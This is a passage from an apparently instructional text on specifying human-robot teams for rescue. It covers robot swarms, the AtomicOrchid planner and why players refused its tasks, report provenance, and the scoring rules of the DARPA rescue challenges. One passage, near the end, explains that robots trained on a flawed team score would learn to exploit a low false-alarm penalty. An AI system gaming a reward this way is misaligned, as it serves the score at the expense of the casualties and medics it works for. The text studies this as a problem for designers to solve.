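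Firefighters in thick smoke may not be able to read a screen. The European GUARDIANS project, whose partners included South Yorkshire's fire service, designed a group of robots to accompany them through large warehouses. *A Robot Swarm Assisting a Human Fire-Fighter* (Penders, Alboul and colleagues, 2011) describes the project. The robots had to follow and react to a person without any communication, so that they could continue their escort if the radio failed. When the radio network was working, it located both people and robots and provided guidance. The team worked with firefighters on how to present that guidance. Unlike DroneResponse's drone commander, who has to approve, correct and choose, the firefighter needs robots that stay close and keep out of the way without being told.

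*Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics* (Carrillo-Zapata, Milner and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews and focus groups with 37 potential users from fire and rescue, storage and bridge inspection. They were generally positive about swarms that collect information or do simple jobs, but preferred a human in the loop for decisions. They also wanted swarms to be transparent, reliable and easy to maintain. Keeping a human in the loop is difficult when a few people supervise many drones, because every decision that needs approval adds to their queue. One way to manage this is to require approval only for decisions that are hard to undo, such as ending a search, and let the drones make reversible ones.

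### What lists of teamwork requirements leave out

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check a specification for gaps. The researchers collected 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research, and sorted them into six categories with 21 subcategories. They then tried the scheme on another 448 requirements from six fields, including emergency response. All 448 fitted one of the six main categories, and 412 also fitted a subcategory.

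Of the 61 emergency requirements, 30 concern what the robots and people must be able to do, including 17 on the system's own capabilities. None of the 61 fall into the following subcategories.

| Subcategory with no emergency requirement | What it would cover in the river search |
|---|---|
| Notice of a change of mode | Telling the commander that a drone has switched from searching to tracking |
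| Visibility of the human's status | Telling the drones that the commander is busy or has changed priorities |
| Monitoring of human performance | Detecting that the commander is overloaded or has stopped answering |
| Override and shutdown | Letting the commander stop a drone or take control of it |
| Failure recovery | Giving the commander enough information and time to respond to a fault |
| System initiation | Deciding who may restart a drone after an emergency stop |

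Emergency teams may still write such requirements, since the 61 came from only four sources and DroneResponse itself includes overrides. But the pattern extends beyond emergencies. Of all 448 requirements, only one dealt with failure recovery, three with starting or restarting the system and four with override or shutdown. People who write requirements seem much more likely to describe a team that is working than one that has started to fail.

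Emergency response has seven requirements about staying in or entering a safe state, but they don't settle what a drone should do when its supervisor doesn't answer. For most robots, a safe state means stopping or withdrawing. If a search drone flies home because nobody has answered, the drone is safe, but a person in the river loses the only camera pointing at them. A checklist can prompt a team to write down a default, but the team still has to decide whom that default should protect.

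The taxonomy's experts also questioned the assumption that people always control robots. They described situations, especially under time pressure, in which a robot might have to guide a person or temporarily overrule one. Nobody in the river search takes orders from a drone, but a planning agent that assigns tasks to rescuers needs requirements for how it directs people, including what happens when a rescuer refuses.

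## A planning agent that directs human rescuers

AtomicOrchid is an outdoor game in which software assigns rescue tasks to people. Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues used it in *Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response* to study how people respond to a planning agent's instructions, including when they refuse them. In the game's story, a satellite with radioactive fuel has crashed in a suburb. Eight players with smartphones have 30 minutes to move targets to safe zones before a virtual radioactive cloud covers the area.

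Each target needs two players with particular roles. A victim needs a medic and a firefighter, an animal needs a medic and a transporter, fuel needs a soldier and a firefighter, and other supplies need a soldier and a transporter. Players can read the radiation level only where they stand, but a commander at headquarters sees the whole cloud. A player's health runs from 100 down to 0 and falls each second by 0.02 times the local radiation level, so a healthy player "dies" in 50 seconds at the maximum level of 100. The agent sends each player a target and a partner, and the player taps to accept or refuse.

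### How the planner models the rescue

The planner uses a multi-agent Markov decision process, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and on what everyone does now. It has five parts:

- **Agents:** the players.
- **States:** the radiation in every grid square, each player's health, position and current task, and each target's position and status.
- **Actions:** a player can stay put, move to one of the eight neighbouring squares, or carry out a task in the square they occupy.
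- **Transition probabilities:** $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that the joint action $a$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$. It covers both the drifting cloud and players who don't end up where the planner sent them.
- **Reward:** the team gains when a target reaches a safe zone and loses when a player's health reaches zero. Every action also has a cost, because it takes effort.

A policy π gives a joint action for every state. Its value is the reward now plus the average value of what may come next:

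$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s, \pi(s)) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

Finding the best policy exactly is infeasible because eight players and 17 targets on a grid of 50 by 55 squares give more than 2 × 10⁴⁰⁰ states. The planner therefore uses simulation to estimate how well each possible team would do at each target. It picks the best combination that gives each player at most one task and each target at most one team, then finds each player a route that limits their radiation dose.

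In simulation, this method completed 71% of the tasks and every player survived. When each player instead went to the nearest task they could do, much like the robots in the three-room example, the players completed 41% of the tasks and all of them died.

These figures depend on assumptions about people. The model allows for players who are slow, get hurt or decline a task, but the simulations that score each team leave out refusals. The planner also needs everyone's location and running speed. In one trial, it calculated that the cloud would reach a target before the players could, but the commander sent them anyway and they rescued it.

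### Two medics, two soldiers and two targets

A made-up example shows how much one refusal can change. Suppose targets A and B each need a medic and a soldier (a pairing the real game doesn't use), and the cloud will reach both in five minutes. A team saves its target only if both members arrive before the cloud.

| Player | Minutes to A | Minutes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Medic 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Medic 2 | 6 | 3 |
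| Soldier 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Soldier 2 | 2 | 6 |

There are four ways to send one medic and one soldier to each target. The best one saves both targets. It sends medic 1 and soldier 2 to A, where they arrive at minute 2, and medic 2 and soldier 1 to B, where both are present at minute 4. If the soldiers swap, soldier 2 reaches B a minute too late, so the team saves only A. If the medics swap, neither medic arrives in time.

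Now suppose soldier 1 has been working with medic 1 and refuses to leave. The planner records that soldier 1 won't go to B and plans again. Because of the refusal, the team can now save only A, though soldier 1 saw only a choice between two partners. If the planner sends soldier 1 and medic 1 to A, then soldier 2, who was already on the way there, has nothing useful to do, and medic 2 waits near B for a soldier who can't arrive in time. Neither soldier 2 nor medic 2 knows why the plan changed.

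### What players did with their instructions

Ramchurn and colleagues ran three sessions with 24 people, mostly students. One session had no planning agent.

| | Session A (no agent) | Session B (agent) | Session C (agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets rescued, out of 16 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Average health at the end | 40 | 91 | 72 |
| Lowest health at the end | 0 | 64 | 41 |

The results favour the agent, but the comparison is weak because only one session ran without it. Each session also had different players and a different commander, which may explain some of the difference.

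The message records help explain why the agent helped. In session A, the commander sent 43 instructions about tasks. Players took up only 15 of them in conversation, and only two led to a rescue. The players arranged the other six rescues themselves. Afterwards, headquarters staff said they had been overloaded by everything they had to consider.

With the agent, commanders sent only 16 instructions about tasks across two sessions. They looked up the agent's assignments 57 times and used most of their messages to steer players around the cloud. They had moved from giving orders to supervising on the loop. The commanders were members of the research team, though, and a fire officer who had never seen the software might not take to that role as easily. Commanders also had little power to overrule the agent. *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2016) reports that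 players carried out only five of the 16 instructions.

The agent made 52 assignments in the two sessions. Players accepted 24 and completed 15 of those. They refused 11. For the other 17, at least one player didn't answer or the two disagreed, but they still completed six. Fischer and colleagues, who count 51 assignments, calculated how often players complied with different kinds of instruction.

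| What the instruction required | How often players complied |
|---|---|
| A new task with the same partner | 91% |
| A new partner after finishing a task | 50% |
| Dropping a task already under way | 22% |

Ten of the 11 refusals came when an instruction interrupted a task. The two players named in an instruction were also much farther apart on average when they refused it (86 metres) than when they accepted it (12 metres).

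An instruction could also fail when the player tried to follow it. One player turned down other offers to follow the agent's instruction, but couldn't find the assigned partner and was reluctant to leave the group. By the time the two met, the partner already had another assignment.

### Planning for refusals in advance

In these trials, the planner responded to a refusal by ruling that player out for that task and replanning for the whole team. Replanning takes computing time and may give other players new instructions for no apparent reason. The new plan may also be just as unwelcome, because the planner records only that one person won't do one task, not that people dislike leaving a partner. The game has two medics, so once both have refused a victim, nobody can rescue that victim.

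*Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response* (Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2015) includes refusals in the planning model. For every group of players N, it defines $\Delta_N(s, a)$ as the probability that exactly those players refuse the joint action $a$ in state $s$ while everyone else accepts. With three players there are eight such groups, including the empty one, and their probabilities add up to 1. If nobody refuses, the rescue goes ahead. Otherwise the planner incurs a penalty and switches to an alternative it has already worked out.

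In the small case above, let each target be worth 10 points and each refusal cost 1, the values in Wu and colleagues' simulations. Suppose soldier 1 refuses the split with probability p and everyone else accepts. Proposing the best plan first is then worth

$$20(1 - p) + (10 - 1)p = 20 - 11p$$

on average. Keeping soldier 1 with medic 1 from the start is worth 10. The planner should therefore propose the split unless soldier 1 is more than 91% likely to refuse. Even at 78%, which is the rate of non-compliance with interruptions in the field trials, asking is worth 11.4 points.

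In this calculation, Wu and colleagues assume that the situation stays the same while people refuse, but the cloud keeps moving. If soldier 1 argued for more than a minute before agreeing to go, it would be too late to save target B. If everyone waited more than three minutes for the answer, the team would lose target A as well. The model also limits how often each player can refuse. In the simulations, a player had to accept after three refusals. This requirement is an expectation in van Lamsweerde's sense, and a phone app can't enforce it.

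Adding refusals makes the search much larger. With three refusals allowed to each of eight players, Wu and colleagues count 6,561 versions of every state, and a planner that searches them together mostly explores long chains of refusals. Their method therefore makes two passes. It first plans as if everyone will accept, then adds the possible refusals and the best response to each, and lowers the score of plans that people are likely to reject.

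In simulations, the method scored about 28 points more than replanning after each refusal, out of a possible 170, and took less time. However, the simulated players' preferences were randomly generated, unlike those of real rescuers. The team also ran two pilot games with eight people each. With ordinary replanning, players refused eight times and completed 75% of the tasks in 19 minutes. With the new method, nobody refused and players completed 80% in 17 minutes. Those percentages would fit a game with 20 targets, which would make the difference one target. Wu and colleagues don't claim the pilots are statistically conclusive.

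### Disobedience or a missing requirement

Wu and colleagues treat a refusal as something to predict, like a change in the wind. A refusal can also be evidence that the specification left out something people need. The refusals in the field trials were so regular that they mostly fit this second reading. Without modeling anyone's psychology, a designer could have prevented many of them with one rule forbidding the planner to interrupt a rescue under way unless continuing is dangerous.

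The two readings lead to different results when a player has information that the planner lacks. Suppose soldier 1 refuses to go to B because a fallen tree blocks the path. A planner that only predicts refusals will send somebody else, who will meet the same tree. If soldier 1 could report the reason, the tree would go on the map and the planner could route everyone around it. But if soldier 1 just prefers working with medic 1, the map needs no correction, and the commander may want to insist. AtomicOrchid can't distinguish these cases because its button records only a refusal. A specification could require a second tap for the reason (blocked, hurt, already carrying someone, would rather not) and state how the planner must respond to each. Prediction would still be useful for preferences that nobody can change.

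Real emergency crews may refuse less often than students. Ramchurn and colleagues note that some agencies, such as the military and fire services, may train their people to obey orders, while medics and transport providers don't always have such training. Obedience solves the problem if the problem was the refusals themselves, but if the planner's rule was wrong, obedience could hide the fault. An obedient crew might put down a casualty halfway to safety because the planner had found a more efficient pairing, and there would be no refusal to show that the rule was wrong.

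Fischer and colleagues tried another remedy. Headquarters had to approve each assignment before players received it, and players who wanted to refuse one had to ask the commander, who could say no. Players accepted 77% of assignments, up from 47%, and completed 72%, up from about 42%, though some of the improvement may have come from changes to the interface. The share of targets rescued barely changed, at 70% (28 of 40) compared with 72% (23 of 32) before. A requirement that people accept most instructions would therefore have been a poor substitute for a requirement about rescues.

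The commander's judgement sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. Two players were already walking to a target but hadn't both tapped "accept", so the planner counted them as free and proposed a different task. The commander noticed and kept them on their original task. In another game, the commander called the agent's assignments "stupid" and replaced three of the targets with ones close to the cloud. Two players died in the attempt, and players rescued only one of the three targets.

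### Advice that the planner can use

People often know things that a planner cannot represent. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, Singh, Miller and Reid (2021) gave 24 people six surveillance tasks with drones. Each person saw the planner's proposal and then some news that the planner could not represent, such as fog over part of the map. They wrote in ordinary English what they would tell the planner. The researchers translated this advice into temporal logic, the notation used for the alpha swarm's requirement, and ran the planner again. For example, the planner can follow an instruction never to take photographs in certain squares, even though it cannot represent the fog there.

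The advice raised the plans' expected score by 10% on average, and made the plan worse in only one of 144 cases. The new plans still fell 8% short of the best possible. People stated a general rule 112 times and gave step-by-step orders 32 times. When given a rule, the planner could improve on the person's own idea, and in the fog task it often found a shorter route than the one the person had drawn. The resulting plan could also look unfamiliar, which might lead people to distrust it, but the study did not test this because participants never saw the new plans.

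The method isn't ready for an emergency. The researchers needed about five minutes to translate one person's advice for one task. The planner then took 55 seconds on average, and more than five minutes on one task. In AtomicOrchid, the cloud would have moved before the plan was ready.

Software can also take account of people without waiting for their advice. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 287 people play an online game in which a person and a software partner collected moving targets. One partner, called Ignorant, pursued the best targets even if the person was already heading for them. Another, called Omit, left those targets alone. When people compared two partners, they chose Ignorant 20% to 23% of the time and Omit 62% to 65% of the time. Teams with Omit scored about as well as teams with Ignorant, doing slightly worse when targets were scarce and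 slightly better, though not significantly, when they were plentiful.

In that game, consideration had almost no downside. A rescue planner that never interrupts a task might sometimes lose a target, so designers would have to measure the effect on rescues before adopting the rule. People's preferences aren't enough to justify it, because people also favoured partners whose scores were close to their own, and nobody should slow down a rescue to make the rescuers feel useful. The software partners in the game gave no orders, so the study supports leaving people's current tasks alone more than it supports any particular way of directing them.

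### Specifying a shared identity

In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama and colleagues consider it too restrictive to treat human behaviour as a response to a stimulus, which is roughly what a table of refusal probabilities does. They turn instead to joint action, in which people coordinate in space and time to bring about a change.

A more ambitious proposal is to specify a shared social identity, so that rescuers regard one another and the agents as members of the same group. Social psychologists use this idea to explain why strangers often help each other in disasters. A shared identity might reduce the refusals in AtomicOrchid, because players who identified with the whole operation might be more willing to change partners.

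But an engineer can't program a feeling of belonging or observe it during a rescue. Questionnaires can measure something close to it afterwards, when it is too late to correct the plan. Mayer and colleagues asked people whether "the bot and I were a team", and when targets were scarce, the answers helped predict which partner they chose.

It is also unclear which group people should identify with. AtomicOrchid players became attached to their current partners within minutes, and that attachment contributed to their refusals. In a real disaster, people also belong to a crew and an agency. If the shared identity became strong, rescuers might not question the agent when they should.

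A more practical specification would state what the agent does and how people should respond. For example, it could require the agent to explain why whenever it splits a team. Testers could then check whether players accept more of the useful splits while still refusing instructions that would send them into the cloud.

### When a report turns out to be wrong

AtomicOrchid's planner received its facts from the game, but a real planner would depend on reports from many people and organisations. *HAC-ER* (Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues, 2015) describes a prototype, also called HAC-ER, that linked such reports to planning, and says that emergency responders validated it. The prototype combined crowdsourcing with machine learning to extract useful information from reports by the public and trusted organisations. This information guided teams of people and drones, and the tasks given to responders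 on the ground. The prototype also tracked provenance, the record of where information came from and what people or software did with it. The later journal article, *A disaster response system based on human-agent collectives* (Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues, 2016), presents this record as a way to keep shared information accountable.

Suppose a resident reports that a bridge is open. Software marks it as open on the shared map, the drone planner leaves it off the drones' inspection routes, and the task planner sends a medic and a firefighter across. Then the resident corrects the report. The drones' routes and the team's instruction are still based on the old version, so updating the map isn't enough. With a provenance record, software can follow links from the withdrawn report to everything that depends on it. A specification might require the system, within 30 seconds of a withdrawal,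 to recheck every unfinished instruction based on the report and tell the people carrying it out whether to continue.

This is a property of the whole group, because the team can still arrive at a closed bridge even if the map is correct, the planner plans correctly from the map it received, and the team follows its instruction. AtomicOrchid's first planner would have had this problem, because it replanned only when players completed or refused a task. That happened 14 times in one session and 18 in the other, or about once every two minutes. A correction that arrived just after a new plan would have had no effect until a player next completed or refused a task.

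Messages between people also go out of date. In one recorded exchange, a commander suggested that a player run to a target, the agent then assigned the player a different one, and the commander advised against the first target 14 seconds after suggesting it. Fischer and colleagues had added timestamps after seeing outdated messages mislead players in earlier games, but a timestamp helps only if the reader checks it. Adding a warning to the old message or removing it would be safer.

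Acting on every change immediately would cause more of the interruptions that players disliked. Replanning already withdrew 20 of the agent's 52 assignments. A specification should therefore have the agent interrupt people at once if a change makes their instruction dangerous, but usually wait until they finish their task if the change only makes the instruction slightly less efficient.

Provenance also helps people judge how much to trust a report. Suppose the bridge is initially equally likely to be open or closed, and each report about it is right 70% of the time. Three independent reports that it is open raise the probability that it is open to about 93%. If two of them only repeat the first, the probability is still 70%. A planner that can't tell that the reports share a source will be far too confident about sending people across.

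Abeywickrama and colleagues want the specification to address technical security and trust together when agencies share such records. A digital signature can show that a message came from the police and that nobody altered it, but it can't show that the message is true or persuade an ambulance crew to rely on it. Withdrawals need protection too, because anyone who could send false ones could cancel rescues.

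Tracing a report may also reveal an informant's name or a patient's medical details. An agency could keep these private and share only a reference number, a time, a reliability rating and any later withdrawal. Other agencies could then find the affected plans and notice repeated reports, but they would have to take the reliability rating on trust. The agencies need to agree beforehand who may see a source, who may withdraw a report and how quickly the others must act on a withdrawal. These agreements belong in W because each agency's planner depends on people in other organisations keeping them.

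## Rescue competitions in which the score defines success

AtomicOrchid's planner compared plans by adding up rewards for rescued targets and subtracting penalties for lost players. A formula like this, which turns every outcome into a number, is called an objective function. When competition organisers publish one, it serves as the specification because it defines success and leaves the method to the teams. A score ranks results without setting a pass mark, unlike a requirement such as "every room is searched within ten minutes", which a group either meets or breaks. Anything the formula omits has no effect on the score, and a good result on one term can make up for a bad result on another.

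DARPA has run two rescue competitions of this kind. In the Subterranean Challenge, robots searched tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces for objects. In the Triage Challenge, which held events in 2024, 2025 and 2026, drones and ground robots find casualties and assess their injuries without touching them.

### One point for a survivor, one point for a drill

Eight teams of robots competed in the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge in Louisville, Kentucky, in September 2021. They looked for manikins that represented survivors, and for phones, backpacks, drills, vents and gas-filled rooms. DARPA awarded one point for each report that named the right type of object and placed it within five metres of its true position. Preliminary runs lasted 30 minutes and the prize run lasted an hour. Up to five people could set up the robots at the entrance, but only one supervisor could then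 communicate with them and see their data. Team CERBERUS won the two-million-dollar first prize, according to Robotics 24/7's *Team CERBERUS and Team Dynamo Win DARPA Subterranean Challenge Final Event*.

Under this score, a team that found three drills would beat a team that found two survivors. That is defensible in a test of mapping and navigation, since a drill in a dark side passage may be as hard to find as a manikin, but it would be a bad requirement for a rescue. The five-metre limit has a similar weakness. A team gets the point for a report four metres off even if solid rock separates the reported position from the survivor, but not for a report six metres off in an open cavern.

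DARPA gave each team a fixed number of reports "to discourage false positives". The limit discourages guessing only while a team expects to need its remaining reports. A team with five minutes and ten reports left might be able to reach only two more objects, so it could use the other eight reports on guesses.

A tie-break can also favour a search that reaches most survivors later. Robohub reports that ties in the 2019 Tunnel Circuit, an earlier round, went to the team whose last successful report came earliest, averaged over its best runs. Suppose one team finds nine objects in the first ten minutes and a tenth at minute 50, while another finds all ten between minutes 30 and 45. The second team would win, although nine of the ten would have waited longer for it if the objects were survivors. Explorer, the leading team in the Tunnel Circuit, scored 25 of a possible 40 points, so 15 objects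 earned it nothing even in its best runs.

### When guessing pays

Casualties were easy to find at first in the Triage Challenge, because in 2024 DARPA put a printed tag beside each one. The rules (DARPA, 2024) offered up to ten points per casualty for correct answers about severe bleeding, respiratory distress, heart rate, breathing rate, wounds and alertness. To encourage quick reports on people who needed immediate care, DARPA offered up to five more points for correct answers about bleeding, breathing and vital signs in the first half of the run, the "golden window". A wrong answer scored zero, the same as no answer, so a robot that had read a tag without examining the casualty could still raise its expected score by guessing every field.

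According to DARPA's *Systems Competition* page, a correct answer about severe bleeding in the 2025 event earned four points, plus two in the golden window, and a wrong answer lost two. This deduction was too small to discourage guessing. Answering was worthwhile for any team that was more than one-third sure, and since the only possible answers were "present" and "absent", one of them was always at least 50% likely.

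The deduction was also the same for missing severe bleeding as for reporting it where there was none. Suppose one casualty in five is bleeding severely. A robot that reports "absent" for everyone in the golden window averages

$$0.8 \times 6 - 0.2 \times 2 = 4.4$$

points out of a possible 6, and misses every casualty who is bleeding to death.

### The price of a false alarm

For the 2026 final, DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) tested separate skills on four short courses before robots worked with medics. On the first course, teams had 15 minutes to locate casualties. The score, rounded to a whole number, was

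$$S = 100 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{T} (L_i - \omega K_i)}{C\,T}\right)$$

The run has T steps of five seconds each. $L_i$ is the number of casualties found by step i, $K_i$ is the number of false alarms reported by then, C is the total number of casualties, and ω is the weight of a false alarm, which DARPA set at 0.5. Earlier finds add more to the score because each find counts at every later step.

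When there are ten casualties, a team that finds one at minute 3 earns 8 points, because 12 of the 15 minutes remain. A team loses 4 points for a false alarm at minute 3 and 1 point for one at minute 12. Teams cannot withdraw a report.

A report that has probability p of being right is worth sending if p is greater than ω(1 − p), which means

$$p > \frac{\omega}{1 + \omega}$$

With ω at 0.5, the threshold is one-third. A team aiming for the highest average score should therefore report a shape that is 40% likely to be a person, unless it can quickly take a better look. If it sends ten such reports, about four will be right and six will send somebody to a place where there is no one to rescue. For a threshold of 80%, ω would have to be 4, eight times DARPA's value.

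DARPA also capped the number of casualties a team could report, "to discourage guessing and preserve network bandwidth", and did not reveal the cap beforehand. A hidden cap deters guessing better than the Subterranean limit did. A team that doesn't know how many reports it has left can't safely use spare ones to guess, because a guess might cause the system to reject a real casualty later.

The formula also lets a team score more by finding some casualties faster than by finding another one. With ten casualties in a 15-minute run, each minute saved on one find is worth two-thirds of a point. Finding six easy casualties a minute sooner adds 4 points, but finding a seventh under rubble at minute 10 adds only 3.3. DARPA has a good reason to reward speed, since some injuries quickly become fatal, but this course gave the same reward for finding someone with a broken ankle as for finding someone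 with a severed artery. A team could miss up to 40% of the casualties and still win the course's prize.

### Calling someone dead

On the second course, teams knew where the casualties were and had five minutes to sort them into five categories: urgent bleeding, urgent breathing trouble, non-urgent and able to walk, non-urgent and unable to walk, and deceased. A wrong classification lost half as many points as a correct one gained, regardless of which categories the robot confused.

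Suppose a robot judges that a motionless casualty is 60% likely to be dead and 40% likely to be bleeding severely. If a correct report earns one point and a wrong one loses half a point, reporting "deceased" has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, while reporting "urgent bleeding" has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1. The robot therefore scores better on average by reporting "deceased", but a medic close by would probably want to check. A better scoring rule would penalise calling a living person dead much more heavily than sending a medic to a body.

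In DroneResponse, a drone commander would look at the images first, but DARPA's rules bar teams from confirming or rejecting the categories that the software proposes, marking areas of interest or submitting reports by hand. While robots are on the course, a supervisor may only steer them by remote control, communicate for safety and trigger emergency stops. DARPA wants approaches that are "mostly autonomous without the need for substantive human interventions". Barring human review makes the score a better measure of the software, but a false alarm that a supervisor would easily have rejected can reach a medic.

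### Twenty points for treating people in time

In 2026, the four teams that did best on the short courses advanced to runs in which medics treated simulated casualties with help from the robots. The score combined the following terms.

| Term | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Medics treat severely injured casualties before they die | 20 |
| Robots locate casualties quickly and accurately | 25 |
| Robots sort casualties quickly and accurately | 25 |
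| The team sets the right evacuation priorities | 15 |
| The team picks the right casualties for the first evacuation vehicles | 15 |
| Robots work autonomously for at least 60% of the run | 15 (bonus) |

If ten casualties would die without treatment, each one that medics treat in time adds 2 points to the first term, so the 15-point autonomy bonus is worth as much as treating seven and a half of them. In a 30-minute run, operators keep the full bonus if they steer robots by hand for up to 12 minutes, but lose all of it if they go one second over. An operator close to the limit might leave a drone stuck when a few seconds of steering would have led a medic to a dying casualty.

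DARPA probably had reasons for giving treatment so little weight. The number of people treated depends partly on the medics, who don't belong to the teams, and DARPA's stated priority is better ways to detect injuries. But the tie-break reduces that weight further. If two teams have equal totals, the one with more points for locating, sorting and prioritising casualties wins, so the winner must have earned fewer points from treatment, the evacuation vehicles and autonomy combined.

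The runs also relied on a generous environment assumption, that no casualty's condition could change during the ten minutes the robots had before the medics were allowed in. But DARPA defines bleeding as urgent if it needs treatment within five minutes. In a real disaster with the same timing, some of the people the robots found first might die before a medic arrived.

Casualties who died during a run no longer counted in the terms for locating and sorting people. The rules don't make clear whether the total, C, also excluded them. If it did, a person who died without being found would not affect the location score, and the death would affect mainly the treatment term.

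The score has no term for the burden on the medics. A wasted walk lowers it only through the penalty for false alarms or by making a medic too late for somebody else. A confusing display lowers the score only if it affects treatment, so a team whose medic had to study the screen for five minutes could score the same as one whose medic understood it immediately.

*When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes a rehearsal with medics by the University of Maryland's team, RoboScout. Two drones and three robot dogs searched a mock motorway pile-up for ten minutes, the same head start as in DARPA's rules. Two medics watched red, yellow and black pins appear on a map and divided the first casualties between them before they went in. One medic called the live pictures "game-changing". The team staged this demonstration itself, but unlike the four short courses, it tested whether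 medics could use the reports.

### Results that depend on how runs are added up

DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* gives the scores for 2024 and 2025. DART, a team led by the research organisation Battelle, won both times. The 2025 event had two courses, one based on a plane crash and the other on a night ambush.

| Team | 2024 score | 2025 crash | 2025 night | 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
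| DART | 92.5 | 536 | 192 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 73.0 | 383 | 247 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 84.0 | 267 | 279 | 546 |
| PRONTO | 30.5 | 321 | 162 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 40.5 | 109 | 278 | 387 |

DART won in 2025 although it came fourth at night. DARPA added the raw points, so the crash course, which produced higher scores, had more influence on the total. If DARPA had weighted the courses equally, scoring each team as a share of the best result on each course, DART would still have won, but UAS-DTU would have overtaken PRONTO. A rescue service that worked mostly at night would have chosen Coordinated Robotics.

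Each team's 2024 score was the average of its best two runs out of three. This reduces the effect of bad luck, but it also hides unreliability, which matters when people are trapped in a collapsed building because a failed run can't be discarded. Of the 33 runs that year, 13 scored zero. Engineering Dynamics scored 0, 62 and 0, and finished sixth of 11 teams.

*UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* (Herschbach, 2026), an article from the winner's own university, reports that RoboScout came from behind to beat DART in the final in Texas in November 2026. The team's leader, Derek Paley, credited a culture of experimentation and field testing. The new score, which included treatment by medics for the first time, may partly explain the change of winner, but the teams had also had another year to improve, and the championship was a single run.

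Herschbach also quotes DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, who said the event had "decisively proven" the superiority of human-machine teams. The scores can't support that claim because the rules describe no run in which medics worked without robots. The final could show which team's robots helped most, but not how many more people the medics treated because of them.

### From the team's score to each robot's reward

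DARPA scores the whole team, so engineers must work out what each robot should do to raise that score. Many researchers now train robots by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. When several robots learn together, the researchers must divide the group's result into a reward for each robot. This is called the credit assignment problem.

Suppose two robots can each go to casualty A or casualty B, and the group scores one point for each different casualty found. There are at least three ways to reward the robots.

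| What the robots do | One point for each robot's own find | Shared group score | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both find A | 1 each | 1 each | 0 each |
| One finds A, the other finds B | 1 each | 2 each | 1 each |

If each robot earns a point for its own find, neither gains by going to B, so the reward does nothing to prevent the earlier problem of three robots all searching room A. The shared score favours splitting up, but it credits both robots when they duplicate each other's work. It would also give a third robot that never left the entrance the same reward as the two that worked.

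The difference reward compares the group's score with what it would have been without that robot:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

Here G is the group's score, z is the joint action (everything the robots do), and $z_{-i}$ is the joint action without robot i. When both robots find A, the group scores 1. Without robot 1 it would still score 1, because robot 2 also found A, so robot 1 gets 1 − 1 = 0. Robot 2 gets 0 for the same reason. When they split up, removing either robot lowers the score from 2 to 1, so each gets 1.

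The method works because $G(z_{-i})$ doesn't depend on what robot i does. If robot i changes its action while the others keep theirs, its reward changes by exactly as much as the group's score, so it can't gain by making the group worse off. The shared score has this property too, but it is much noisier in a large team. Suppose the number of casualties that 19 other robots find varies from run to run with a standard deviation of two. With the shared score, a robot would need about 32 runs of each choice before one extra casualty stood out from that variation. The difference reward removes most of the variation by subtracting what the others found.

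Giving both robots zero is slightly odd, since one of them did need to find A. If both robots learned from it and went to B next time, nobody would find A. Training therefore has to let the robots try different choices, so that one can discover that going back to A now earns a point.

DARPA's scoring penalizes duplication. In the 2026 rules, a report with a new identity number counts as a new casualty, and only one number can match each real person, so if two robots report A under different numbers, the second report seems to count as a false alarm. When both reports arrive at about the same time, the group scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 of a find. Removing either robot would raise this to 1, so each robot's difference reward is −0.5.

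Calculating what the group would have scored without a particular robot can be hard. Software can delete that robot's reports from the log of a real run and rescore the run, which is enough to catch duplicate reports. But a drone that only relays radio messages has no reports to delete, even though the others' reports might never have reached the base without it. To credit that drone properly, engineers need a simulator that can rerun the search without it.

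### When the group's score is wrong

Since each difference reward is calculated from G, any flaw in G also affects the difference rewards. With DARPA's penalty, immediately reporting the shape that is 40% likely to be a person is worth 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1 of a find to the group on average, and the robot's difference reward is the same. Robots trained this way will learn to send the report and leave a medic to discover the mistakes. Better credit assignment would make the problem worse, because the robots would learn more reliably to exploit the low penalty.

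If finding six people sooner adds more to the group's score than finding a seventh under the rubble, every robot's reward will favour the quicker finds. Changing how the robots share the credit can't help, because the group's total already ranks the quicker finds higher.

A backup drone earns no reward in a run where no other drone breaks down, so a group trained without breakdowns would learn to treat backups as useless, even if G were perfect. Engineers can fix this by correcting the environment assumptions rather than G, making drones fail as often in training as they do in the field.

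Some faults in G can be fixed by changing its numbers, such as by raising the penalty for false alarms or for calling a living person dead. Leaving people unfound may be better handled by a condition outside the score, so that speed cannot compensate for it. DARPA already has such a condition and withholds the location prize from teams that find fewer than 60% of the casualties. A rescue service could require robots to search every accessible part of the site, and then use the score only to choose between teams that do so.

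## Norms for a firefighting drone

A rescue team should meet some conditions however well it scores, such as staying with a casualty or not filming people in their homes. SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules are one way to write such conditions for a machine. They are close enough to English for lawyers and doctors to work on them.

GSSI Robotics' *Firefighter Scenario* takes a small set of rules for a firefighting drone from a 2025 journal article by Sinem Getir Yaman and colleagues. The drone looks for fires with a thermal camera and sends video to remote operators. It can also sound an alarm and spray water until firefighters arrive.

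### Triggers, responses and exceptions

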